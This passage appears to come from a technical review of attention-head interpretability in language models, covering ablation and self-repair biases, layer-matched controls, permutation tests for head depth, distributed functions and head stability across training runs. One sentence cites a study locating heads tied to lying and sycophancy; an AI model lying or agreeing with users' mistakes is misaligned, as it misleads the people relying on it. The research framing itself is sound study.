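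For late heads, ablation errs in the other direction. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect (DE), the part of that logit that the head itself adds:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

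If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens.

Even a head with no later heads or MLP blocks after it can look less important than it is. The final normalisation divides the stream by a factor *S* that depends on its size. If losing a head makes the stream smaller, the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the logit as

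$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where *S'* is the factor after the ablation. Take a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5 and a ratio *S/S'* of 1.02. The normalisation adds 0.30 and the missing head costs 0.51, so the logit falls by just 0.21. A 2 per cent change in size has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

Ablation therefore tends to overrate early heads and underrate late ones, while direct attribution tends to do the reverse. Evidence that heads sit at a certain depth is more convincing when it comes from a measure biased against that depth, or when measures with different biases agree. The evidence for late retrieval heads in Qwen3-8B is fairly convincing by this standard, because activation patching, which counts indirect effects too, also found its most effective heads mostly in the last three layers.

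### Output sizes and gradients

Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the residual stream grows rapidly with depth while attention and MLP outputs grow more slowly. Relative to the stream, a layer's contribution drops sharply around the middle of the model, especially for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) attributes weak late layers to this growth. As the stream vector gets longer, a layer must write a larger update to change its direction, but weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages large updates.

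A late layer's output can therefore be larger than an early layer's in raw size but smaller relative to the stream. Suppose an early layer adds a vector of length 2 to a stream of length 10, and a late layer adds one of length 8 to a stream of length 100. The late output is four times as large, but it is 8 per cent of the stream's length, compared with 20 per cent for the early output.

This matters for the gradient-times-activation score of Ma and colleagues, who trained their classifier on the outputs of heads. Unless the classifier learned weights that cancel the differences in output size, its scores will be higher for late heads. The layer averages in its input could strengthen this bias. Csordás and colleagues measured whole layers and blocks, not single heads, so the bias is an inference. Researchers could check it by rescaling every head's output to the same average size and retraining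 the classifier.

Gradients can themselves be biased by layer depth. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports average gradient sizes of 0.139, 0.172, 0.093 and 0.052 in layers 0 to 3 of small transformers trained to sort. Across ten training runs, gradients overstated the importance of 21 heads in layer 1 and none in layer 3, and understated the importance of one head in layer 1 and 17 in layer 3. This bias favours early heads, but it doesn't apply to Ma and colleagues' score, because that score's gradient passes through the classifier and not through the model's later layers.

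It matters more for methods that use gradients to estimate activation patching results. *AtP* (2024) shows that these methods can miss a component when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a head's direct effect is 1.0 and the method estimates its indirect effect as −0.9, the head scores 0.1. If the true indirect effect is −0.5, the head's total effect is 0.5, five times its score. Heads near the top have few later components to act through, so these methods probably miss fewer of them, but that too is an inference.

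Dividing each head's score by the total for its layer removes such differences in scale. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) describes this as one way to rank heads. It helps identify the most important heads within a layer, but it can't show which layers matter, because every layer's scores then add up to one, even if only layer 16 contributes to the task.

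### Copying heads in GPT-2 small

Layer-matched controls keep the original scores but compare heads with others from the same layers. Huang's study of GPT-2 small is the most careful example for single heads. Huang built 1,000 control sets, each replacing all five copying heads with other heads from the same layers.

Ablating one of the copying heads lowers the right word's log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. The factor is 0.97 for random heads and 0.95 for layer-matched heads. None of the 1,000 layer-matched sets had an effect close to that of the copying heads, so the copying heads' layer position does not explain their effect.

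It is less clear that the heads are specialised for copying. Ablating them worsened performance on addition by about 0.27 nats and on copying by 0.139 nats more. Two thirds of the effect on copying therefore also appeared on addition, which involves no repeated sequence. The 0.139-nat difference is within the range for random sets of heads, where the middle 90 per cent of differences between the tasks ran from −0.130 to 0.163.

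GPT-2 small is also poorly suited to a comparison involving addition, because it can't add. It gave the right sum a typical probability of about one in 1,700. Scoring by log-probability avoids a floor effect, but the model has no working method of addition to damage, so the test can only show whether ablation disrupts its predictions about numbers in general. On the copying task, the model was right 99.5 per cent of the time. With accuracy so close to the ceiling, ablation can greatly reduce the model's confidence without lowering the score, because the top word stays the same.

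The mistake Huang found in existing ablation code, zeroing channels after the output projection instead of before it, also confuses heads with layers. Suppose a layer has two heads with outputs 3 and 1, and the output projection writes their sum to one channel and their difference to another, giving 4 and 2. Removing the first head before the projection leaves 1 and −1. Zeroing the first channel after the projection leaves 0 and 2, and the 2 still depends on both heads. A map made the second way labels arbitrary slices of each layer's output as heads. It might still tell us something about layers, but it can't identify which heads matter. Ma and colleagues scaled each head's values before the projection, so their masking avoids the error.

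### When the first layer is the control

Layer matching works poorly if almost any head in the layer is essential. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested three models with about a billion active parameters on tasks such as continuing a sequence of weekdays or consecutive numbers. In OLMo 1B, the five heads with the most suitable attention pattern were all in layer 0, and removing them cut accuracy from 80.5 per cent to zero.

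Ten random sets of five other heads from layer 0 cut it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. The chosen heads cut it by more, but without this control they would have looked like a complete mechanism for adding one. In Pythia 1B, the effects of the matched sets ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1.

Xu's results for a different number task were much clearer. The model had to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Removing Pythia 1B's five selected heads, in layers 4, 6, 7, 8 and 11, lowered accuracy by 69 points. Removing any of ten matched sets had no effect. This is good evidence that the selected heads are specialised for comparing numbers, or at least for fetching the first year, and the evidence doesn't depend on which layers they occupy.

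Huang's layer-matched sets did little harm even though most of their heads were in the first two layers. This may be because Huang removed heads one at a time and averaged the losses, while Xu removed five at once. A layer may still work after losing any one head but not after losing five, so a control should remove as many heads together as the main experiment does.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) also found that altering retrieval heads reduced retrieval accuracy more than altering other heads in the same layers. Bayram identified the retrieval heads with a simplified copy-paste score. Many models encode position by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key, some pairs quickly and others slowly. In OLMo-2-7B, Bayram set the 16 slowest-rotating of 128 dimensions to zero in 30 retrieval heads together. The model's accuracy at finding a code in a 4,096-token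 text fell from 100 to 88.5 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when the same change was made to 30 control heads from the same layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 31 per cent after the change to the retrieval heads and 92 per cent after the change to the control heads.

### How much random sets differ

Many studies compare their chosen heads with a single random set. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Das played audio models a recording of six speakers and asked what one speaker talked about. Das could make a model describe a chosen speaker by shifting the attention of selected heads.

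In Ultravox, an audio model built on Llama-3.1-8B, five random sets of 29 heads with identical numbers per layer succeeded on 0.8 to 65.0 per cent of trials. In Qwen2-Audio, five sets of 34 heads succeeded on 13.3 to 15.8 per cent. With only one random set in Ultravox, a researcher could have concluded that the selected heads were far better or far worse than chance. Das reports that one comparison did have the wrong sign until four more draws corrected it.

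Testing on more questions makes the score of one random set of heads more precise, but the uncertainty comes mainly from which heads are in the set.

The results also depend on the type of intervention. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* tests 12 selected sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. On a steering score from −1 to 1, individual layer-matched control sets scored between −0.34 and 0.84, and none of the 12 selected sets did significantly better than its controls. Results from masking varied much less. Masking two of the selected sets lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.116 and 0.126, while the average effect of masking their 250 matched sets was close to zero. The model evidently has many heads that can redirect an answer but few that are necessary for the right one.

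An apparent difference between heads can also disappear when they are matched by depth. Das split 100 speaker-tracking heads in Ultravox into halves by how much attention they gave to the audio, which mostly separated them by layer. The half that gave less steered the model on 85.0 per cent of trials and the half that gave more on 64.7 per cent, so strong attention to audio looked like a disadvantage. With the halves matched for depth, the figures were 68.7 and 67.7 per cent.

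### Shuffling within layers

Researchers can also shuffle the labels "retrieval head" and "other head" within each layer instead of drawing control sets. Each layer then keeps its number of retrieval heads, so any difference that remains must be between heads of the same layer.

Bayram used this method to test whether retrieval heads have larger query weights than other heads. In LLaMA-2-7B they did, and a standard test that treated all 1,024 heads as independent gave p = 0.000007. Shuffling within layers gave p = 0.43. If query weights are larger in some layers and those layers contain many retrieval heads, the two groups will differ even if heads within a layer are all alike. In Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B the difference was still significant after shuffling within layers, but retrieval heads had larger query weights in one model and smaller ones in the other.

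The same method can test whether two functions use the same heads or only the same layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies it to lying and sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistake. In Qwen3-8B, the top 34 heads for each behaviour had 25 in common, compared with about one expected by chance. The overlap remained significant after shuffling within layers, both in Qwen3-8B and in seven other models. Applying the method to the retrieval and arithmetic heads of one model would show whether the heads that fetch numbers for a sum are the model's ordinary retrieval heads.

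Shuffling head labels within layers can't show that retrieval heads and arithmetic heads sit at different depths. Each shuffled set has as many heads in each layer as the original, so its average depth stays the same. A test of depth has to shuffle labels across layers.

### A permutation test for depth

Of the work discussed here, only *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) formally tests whether functional groups of heads differ in depth. It studies two-step questions in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers and 720 heads. In one prompt, the model has to name the head of state of the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen, which requires an intermediate fact (Portugal).

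They first ran the model on a prompt with a different person, such as Lionel Messi. Then they restored one head's output from the original prompt and measured how much of the preference for the original answer came back:

$$IE = \frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here *m* is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the other person. If *m* is 4 on the original prompt, −2 on the changed prompt and −1.7 after the head is restored, the effect is 0.3/6, or 5 per cent.

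Across 100 cases, 54 heads had an average effect of at least 1 per cent on the intermediate fact or the final answer. Zhao and colleagues assigned a head to one of the two if its effect on that one was more than twice its effect on the other. This gave 14 heads for the intermediate fact, with a median layer of 23, and nine for the final answer, with a median layer of 31. The remaining 31 heads served both.

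To find out whether chance could produce a gap of eight layers, they pooled the layer numbers of the 23 specialised heads, dealt them out at random into groups of 14 and nine, and recorded the new gap between the medians. They repeated this many times. The p-value is the share of random deals with a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction:

$$p = \frac{\#\{|T_{\text{perm}}| \ge |T_{\text{obs}}|\}}{N_{\text{perm}}}$$

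The result was 0.016, so about one random deal in 60 matched the real gap.

A smaller case shows why the number of heads matters. Suppose three retrieval heads are in layers 10, 12 and 14, and three arithmetic heads are in layers 20, 22 and 24. The medians differ by ten layers. There are 20 ways to assign the two labels to the six heads, three heads per label, and four of them give a median gap of at least ten layers, so p = 0.2. The test can't rule out chance here, even though the two groups don't overlap.

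Zhao and colleagues describe their finding as a systematic shift rather than a clean separation, which seems right. The 31 shared heads outnumber the specialised ones, and the test excludes them. Comparing all 45 heads that matter for the intermediate fact with all 40 that matter for the final answer would probably show a smaller gap.

Zhao and colleagues also used different prompts, measuring the intermediate fact with a short question about it and the final answer with the full two-step question. The later heads might therefore reflect a longer or harder prompt rather than a separate function. The test also treats the 23 heads as independent, although heads in the same layer receive the same input. Both groups help recall facts, so the result shows that researchers can detect a depth difference between groups of heads, but it is not evidence about arithmetic heads.

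### Applying the test to retrieval, recall and arithmetic

No published study appears to have run such a test on retrieval, recall and arithmetic heads. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* includes many significance tests, but they compare activation strength on two kinds of question, not the depths of two sets of heads.

Comparing the three functions would require prompts that differ in little besides the function they test. Stolfo and colleagues' text about Paul's seven pens and four apples could supply them. After the same sentence, a model could answer how many apples Paul has (retrieval), how many things he has altogether (arithmetic) or how many sides a triangle has (recall). All three answers are short numbers, so a measure could not separate the tasks by detecting digits or counting tokens.

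Researchers would then measure how much removing each head lowers performance on each of the three tasks, and subtract the head's average effect across the tasks from its effect on each one. An early head whose removal lowers performance by 0.8 on every task would score zero for all three. A head whose removal lowers performance by 0.1 on retrieval, 0.1 on recall and 0.7 on arithmetic would score 0.4 for arithmetic. This would remove much of the general damage that makes early heads look important, but if self-repair had hidden a late head's effect, the subtraction couldn't recover it.

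The search for heads would have to cover the whole model. Such a comparison couldn't use the five heads that Mamidanna and colleagues found for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, because they searched only layers 15 and 16. Five heads would also be too few to detect anything but a large difference. In models with grouped-query attention, it would be safer to count heads that share keys as one. Bayram found 47 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 1.5 in each group that had any, so they would count as about 31.

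A gap between medians would be a poor statistic for recall, because Kahardipraja and colleagues found parametric heads both above and below the in-context heads. It would be better to calculate the share of each group at or below each layer, and use the largest difference between the two shares. If half the recall heads were in layer 3, half in layer 29 and all the retrieval heads in layer 16, the medians would be equal, but half the recall heads and none of the retrieval heads would be at or below layer 8. The shuffling would work as before.

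Zhao and colleagues shuffled the labels of heads they had already selected, which doesn't show whether the selection itself favoured certain layers. In a second test, researchers could randomly swap the labels of the three questions for each text, then select the heads again from the relabelled results. Any bias in the measure towards early or late layers would then affect the shuffled results too. This test would need no further runs of the model, because each head's effect on each question would already be recorded.

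## Evidence that functions are spread over heads and layers

Comparing the depths of retrieval heads and arithmetic heads requires sorting heads by function, which researchers can't do cleanly if several heads share one function or one head has several. Some earlier results suggest that this happens. Of the 54 heads important for Zhao and colleagues' two-step questions, 31 served both steps, and Jiang and colleagues found math heads dispersed through models that process images.

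A function split over several heads still has a single depth if those heads are all in one layer, such as six heads in layer 15. It has no single depth if it is split between layers that are far apart, such as layers 2 and 28.

### How heads can share work

The outputs of the heads in a layer add up, and later layers receive only the sum. If a model needs a vector of length 1.0 in some direction, one head can write all of it, or two heads can write 0.6 and 0.4. The result is the same, so training does little to confine the function to one head. A single head also has room for more than one function. In Llama-3.1-8B, a head can move 128 numbers from each position it attends to, and it can attend to different things in different texts.

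He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, use the term "attention superposition" for both kinds of sharing and collect evidence for it from earlier work. "Successor" heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also complete acronyms and copy words. In a toy model, five known functions shared two heads. An attempt to interpret the heads of GPT-2 failed for more than 90 per cent of them, though this may be due as much to the interpreters' tools as to the heads.

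### Taking the weights apart

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took apart a four-layer model with 67 million parameters without treating the head as a unit. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c \vec{U}_c \vec{V}_c^{\top}$$

Piece *c* reads along the direction *V_c* and writes along *U_c*. The pieces are trained so that only a few are needed on any one input. Removing the others should leave the model's output almost unchanged, even when an adversary picks the most harmful combination to remove.

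A layer's query matrix contains the query weights of all its heads, so a piece of the matrix can lie within one head or span several. In layer 1, which Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces were in use, and all of them spanned more than one head.

Bushnaq and colleagues call this "only indirect evidence of distributed computations", since a piece may have weight in a head without doing anything useful there. The criterion is also easy to meet, because a trace of weight in a second head is enough. One query piece, which responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" after "it" or "there", has most of its weight in two heads and a negligible amount in the rest.

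Bushnaq and colleagues have better evidence for one behaviour, attending to the previous token. Head 1 of layer 1 does this most, with about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token. When the researchers removed one query piece, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that normally attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no visible effect, so a single mechanism controls this behaviour in several heads.

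It is less clear that these heads have a single function, because they seem to read mostly different information from the tokens they attend to. The same query piece, paired with a different key piece, also makes Head 1 attend to punctuation and line breaks. A researcher who labelled it a "previous-token head" would miss this behaviour and the other heads that look at the previous token.

The study offers only limited evidence about depth, however, because each piece belongs to one weight matrix and so to one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues can combine pieces from different layers into larger components, but they rarely did so. Their results on attention are about sharing within a layer, and their model is far smaller than those in which researchers have looked for arithmetic heads.

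### Narrow rules for fetching numbers

He and colleagues tried to separate functions by replacing each attention layer with a much larger set of simpler heads, a design they call Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 of these units replace the 32 heads of a layer, and only 128 of them are active at any token. Each unit reads one number from each position and writes in one direction:

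$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j w_v, \qquad \text{output}_i = z_i\, w_o$$

As before, *a_ij* is the attention weight and *x_j* is the residual stream at position *j*. The vector *w_v* reduces the stream to a single number, and *w_o* is the unit's fixed output direction. He et al. trained the units of each layer together to reproduce the original attention layer's output.

For the prompt "36 + 62 =", He and colleagues show six units from a family of arithmetic units. These six bring information about the two numbers to the last token, and each follows a narrow rule.

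| Number | Layer | What the three units respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 16 | A first number from 27 to 43; one ending in 4, 5 or 6; one ending in 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | 15 | A second number ending in 2; one from 55 to 99; one from 38 to 63 |

Units identify 36 only in combination, because it is the only number from 27 to 43 whose last digit is in both of the other two ranges. Similarly, 62 is the only number from 55 to 63 that ends in 2.

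All six units lie in the middle of the 32-layer model, at relative depths of 0.47 and 0.50. This fits what Mamidanna and colleagues found in the closely related Llama-3-8B, where one head in layer 16 attends to the first number and one in layer 15 attends to the second. The units may well each perform part of what those two heads do. If so, "fetching a number" is several functions inside one head, and separating them doesn't change the depth.

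The units are also not strictly arithmetic, since one in layer 15 that responds to second numbers ending in 4 is also strongly active on the football formation "4-4-2". Another responds to 7, 11 and their multiples in multiplication and division but not in addition or subtraction. Because He and colleagues list only examples and don't count arithmetic units by layer, their list can't show that all such units lie in layers 15 and 16.

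In the much smaller Pythia-160M, He and colleagues traced each unit back to the original heads of its layer and counted how many heads were needed to account for 90 per cent of the unit's output. About half of the units need one head, about a quarter need two, an eighth need three, and the last eighth need more. (The paper's main text gives a lower figure for units spread over several heads, about 25 per cent.) One unit, which predicts "you" when an earlier phrase with "you" recurs, draws almost equally on heads 0 and 7 of layer 5.

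Splitting within a layer is therefore common, at least in this small model, but far from universal. He and colleagues note that their method decomposes each layer separately, so it can't detect a function that the model carries out in more than one layer.

### Self-repair and hidden heads

Ablation can miss part of a function's spread because other components may compensate for the ablated one, which is called self-repair. *Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2023 study of GPT-2 small, gives the standard example. The prompt introduces Mary and John, then breaks off just as John is handing someone a drink, so the next word should be "Mary". Three "name mover" heads help write that name, and eight backup heads take over when researchers ablate those three. Later in 2023, McGrath and colleagues called this kind of compensation the Hydra effect, and in 2024 Rushing and Nanda found late MLP neurons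 that also compensate for a missing head.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backup heads mask the effect of removing the name movers. The intact model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 2.57 logits, and removing the three name movers changes this by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A study that removed heads one at a time would therefore underestimate the importance of both groups.

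To find backups, Gong and colleagues compare a head's effect before and after removing a known set *S*:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

The first term is how much the model's output changes when head *u* is removed after *S* has already been removed. The second is how much it changes when only *u* is removed. A head that matters equally in both cases scores zero, and a backup head scores high. The score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

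Gong and colleagues also removed 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in how much their removal harmed the task and shifted the output. After these removals, ranking the heads picked out the backups no better than chance, so the backups' response to losing the name movers isn't just a general reaction to damage.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They argue that the compensating component was already pushing against the missing one, so that ablation only releases it. Instead of simply deleting a signal, they varied its strength λ, from 1 (the intact model) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later component *r* then followed a straight line:

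$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Suppose *own* is 0.5 and γ is −0.5. In the intact model the two terms cancel, so the component appears to contribute nothing. When the signal is removed, it contributes 0.5, even though the component itself is the same.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged statements true or false. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 components, and 52 of those had a negative slope. The lines also predicted the results at doses not used to fit them, which would not happen if a component switched on at some threshold. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach showed the same linear relationship, all with negative slopes. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their outputs were related to truth or falsity, so the proportions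 may not hold for components in general.

Gong and colleagues' figure of 1.9 doesn't settle the disagreement. If the signal in the example above adds 1.0 to the right answer, removing it does 0.5 of damage, removing the later component alone does none, and removing both does 1.0. The joint damage is twice the sum of the separate effects, even though the example involves no switch.

The distinction matters for claims about spread, because a head that opposes another head does not share its function. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found signs of both backup and reduced suppression in Pythia-410M. As ten retrieval heads were lost one after another, backup heads responded more strongly, while heads that normally suppress copying did so less and less, until the suppression had almost gone by the tenth. Some of what looks like spare retrieval capacity may therefore be reduced suppression.

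Self-repair probably also affects how deep a function appears to be. Only components that run after a head can compensate for its removal, and these are the MLP block in the same layer and everything in later layers. A list that includes compensating components will therefore tend to extend into later layers than a list made from the intact model.

### Removing five heads

The best reply to all this is that removing very few heads can ruin an ability while leaving others intact. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, showed this in six Llama and Qwen models. They switched off random sets of heads, recorded the accuracy each time, and estimated the effect of each head from

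$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

where *y* lists the accuracies, Φ records which heads were off in each run, and *x* contains the effect of each head. The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. It treats interactions between heads, including self-repair, as noise.

They then removed the five heads estimated to be most harmful. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

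| Model | GSM8K, intact | Points lost | Share lost | MBPP, intact | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 | 22.8 | 69% | 32.2 | 6.9 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 40.8 | 62% | 46.2 | 10.4 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 40.6 | 52% | 58.4 | 11.7 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 | 31.7 | 50% | 53.6 | 49.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.6 | 60.5 | 73% | 37.6 | 34.9 | 93% |
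| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.8 | 23.3 | 51% | 36.0 | 36.0 | 100% |

The average on four general benchmarks fell by less than 4 points in every case. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K by about 6 points but did not lower its score on plain arithmetic, while removing the selected heads lowered the arithmetic score by 60 points. Bair and colleagues did not match the random heads by layer, but layer alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

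The figures don't consistently support their conclusion that larger models localise abilities more strongly. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-14B lost far fewer points than Qwen2.5-7B, and in the Llama family the smallest model lost the largest share of its accuracy. Five heads are also a larger share of the heads in a small model, about 1 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B and half a per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

Llama-3.1-8B has five math heads, one each in layers 12, 13 and 15 and two in layer 16. Removing two of them, head 13 of layer 15 and head 21 of layer 16, causes most of the damage, a combined loss of 35 points. Bair and colleagues note that earlier work on this model found that these two heads attend to the second and first number of a sum, respectively. He and colleagues also found units that fetch the second number in layer 15 and the first in layer 16. Most of the damage to "mathematical ability" therefore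 comes from losing two heads that retrieve numbers.

The other three are less certain because each head was switched off in only about two of the 100 runs in this test, and different random seeds gave different lists. Bair and colleagues also left out "universal" heads, whose removal harms almost everything. In the Llama models these are all in the first two layers, so the lists contain fewer early heads than an unfiltered search would give.

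### Critical and replaceable heads in one layer

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, wanted to replace most of the heads in Qwen3-1.7B with a kind of attention that takes less compute and compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary. To find which heads had to stay, they ran prompts with a hidden needle and replaced each head's output with its output for a different needle. They held all later attention outputs fixed so that later heads could not compensate. They also traced which earlier heads fed the important ones.

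Of the model's 448 heads, 29 were critical, meaning the swap moved the answer by at least 1 per cent of the difference between the two prompts. For another 407, the swap moved it by less than half a per cent. Removing the top few heads reduced retrieval from near-perfect to a small fraction, while removing the same number of random heads did little harm.

Ten layers each contain a critical head and several replaceable ones. This is good evidence that individual heads are specialised rather than whole layers, since a label such as "retrieval layer" would be wrong for most of the heads in that layer.

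The nine mixed layers that Tan and colleagues list are all between layers 19 and 27 of a 28-layer model, at relative depths of 0.68 to 0.96. They call the critical heads "scattered", but the heads are scattered among other heads within the upper third of the stack. Specialised heads can sit at similar depths even if no layer is specialised. Holding later attention fixed may bias the results somewhat towards late heads, though the search for heads that feed into them should offset part of this.

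Tan and colleagues rebuilt a model, keeping ordinary attention in a quarter of the heads. They chose those heads in several ways and retrained the model each time.

| Heads that kept ordinary attention | Accuracy with one needle, 16,000 to 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Random, from the whole model | 59.4% |
| The same fixed share in each layer | 85.6% |
| The most important in each layer | 91.1% |
| The most important in the whole model | 98.7% |

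Choosing which heads to keep from the whole model worked better than keeping the same number in every layer, so the important heads are not evenly distributed over depth. When only one eighth of the heads were kept, however, the model did better if every layer had at least one of them (88.7 against 81.4 per cent), so layers without a top-ranked head evidently contribute too.

The critical heads are not enough on their own. Keeping 10 per cent of the heads leaves about 45, which is more than the 29 critical ones. Yet accuracy with several needles was only 18.7 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent when a quarter of the heads were kept. Tan and colleagues suggest that their importance scores are incomplete or that the retraining can't preserve the ability with so few heads. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads for a task and removed most of the others, the model also did poorly.

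These results reconcile much of the evidence that functions are spread over many heads with the evidence that they are concentrated in a few. Removing five particular heads can break an ability that also depends on hundreds of others. Ablation finds the heads a model can't do without, which may be a small fraction of the heads involved.

### Few heads, different depths

Bair and colleagues' data for Llama-3.1-8B also show whether the few heads that an ability depends on sit at the same depth. Besides the random sets, they used a slower search that removed each remaining head in turn, left out the one whose removal did the most harm, and repeated this until five heads were gone. Because this search tests each head directly, it should pick up fewer irrelevant heads.

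| Ability | Points lost | Layers of the five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 55.4 of 78.5 | 0, 15, 16, 18, 18 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 20.0 of 58.4 | 7, 18, 24, 24, 26 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 of 65.5 | 0, 0, 13, 18, 18 |

Rhyming depends on few heads, but they are spread across layers. Removing five heads eliminates nine tenths of the model's rhyming ability. Two of the five are in layer 0, two are in layer 18, and one is in between. Their mean layer is 9.8, but none of them is within three layers of it. Every search method that Bair and colleagues tried found the same head in layer 0, so the early end of the range is unlikely to be an accident.

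The heads for word problems in the same model are closer together, with four of the five in layers 15 to 18. Under the same method, both abilities are therefore concentrated in a few heads, but only the word-problem heads are also concentrated in depth.

Heads that matter for mathematics can be far apart in depth. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model whose GSM8K score fell the most, three of the five heads are in layer 0, one is in layer 1 and one is in layer 20 of 28. The early ones may not be specific to mathematics. The general benchmarks were multiple-choice tests scored by the likelihood of fixed answers, so a head that the model needs for writing any long solution could be mistaken for a math head. This objection doesn't apply to Llama-3.1-8B, whose performance on plain arithmetic collapsed even though it was also scored by likelihood.

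In Llama-3.2-1B, the depth of the "math heads" depends on which mathematics test researchers use to find them. Removing the five heads found with GSM8K lowered the model's GSM8K score by 22.8 points but its plain arithmetic score by only 2. A separate search using plain arithmetic found five different heads, three of which are in layer 11 of 16 and share keys.

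## Comparisons across models, training runs and architectures

Every result on Llama-3.1-8B comes from a single pretraining run. A second run with the same code and data would start from different random weights, and its retrieval heads might end up in other layers. Claiming that a function has a typical depth requires knowing how much that depth varies between runs, model families and architectures.

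### Retraining the same model

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used small models because retraining an 8-billion-parameter model many times would be very expensive. They trained each of 24 designs, with 2, 4 or 8 layers, 50 times and each of two versions of GPT-2 small five times, using a different random seed for each run.

They then ran the same 100 prompts through every copy and recorded each head's table of attention weights. To compare two heads, they flattened the tables into vectors, took the cosine between them and averaged it over the prompts. A head's stability is its similarity to the best-matching head in the same layer of another copy, averaged over all the other copies:

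$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m} \max_{j}\, \bar{s}_{ij}^{(m,n)}$$

Here *N* is the number of copies, *m* is the copy that contains head *i*, and *j* runs over the heads in the same layer of copy *n*.

In one 8-layer design, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. In the 8-layer and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was at a relative depth of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The heads that bring numbers to the last token for arithmetic in Llama-3-8B are at relative depths of 0.47 and 0.50, so they may also be relatively unstable if large models behave the same way.

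Middle-layer heads don't seem to move far, though. When Bali and colleagues compared each head with heads in every layer, most best matches were still in the same layer, and when a middle-layer head's best match was elsewhere, it was usually in a neighbouring layer. A retrained Llama might therefore have its number-fetching heads in layer 14 or 17, but probably not in layer 3.

The dip in the middle layers may be partly due to the measure. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer, while middle-layer heads are more distinctive. A head with many near-copies in its layer is easy to match closely in another training run, even if no particular head has recurred.

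Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which Bali and colleagues attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. But some of the fall comes from how similarity is calculated. A head that always attends to the previous token and a head that always attends to the first token have identical weights at the first two positions, because the first token can attend only to itself and the second token's previous token is the first. Their similarity on a prompt of *n* tokens is therefore 2/*n*, which is 0.4 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50.

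The training recipe also affects how reliably a head recurs, so the head's task alone does not determine it. Switching the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient update, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and hardly changed how well the models predicted text.

### What relative depth predicts

Bali and colleagues also compared heads across architectures by measuring how far apart each head's outputs were on different prompts. They then mapped the heads so that those with similar sets of distances were close together. The heads grouped by relative depth, even though the architectures had different numbers of layers. Bali and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends more on its relative position than on details such as the number of layers.

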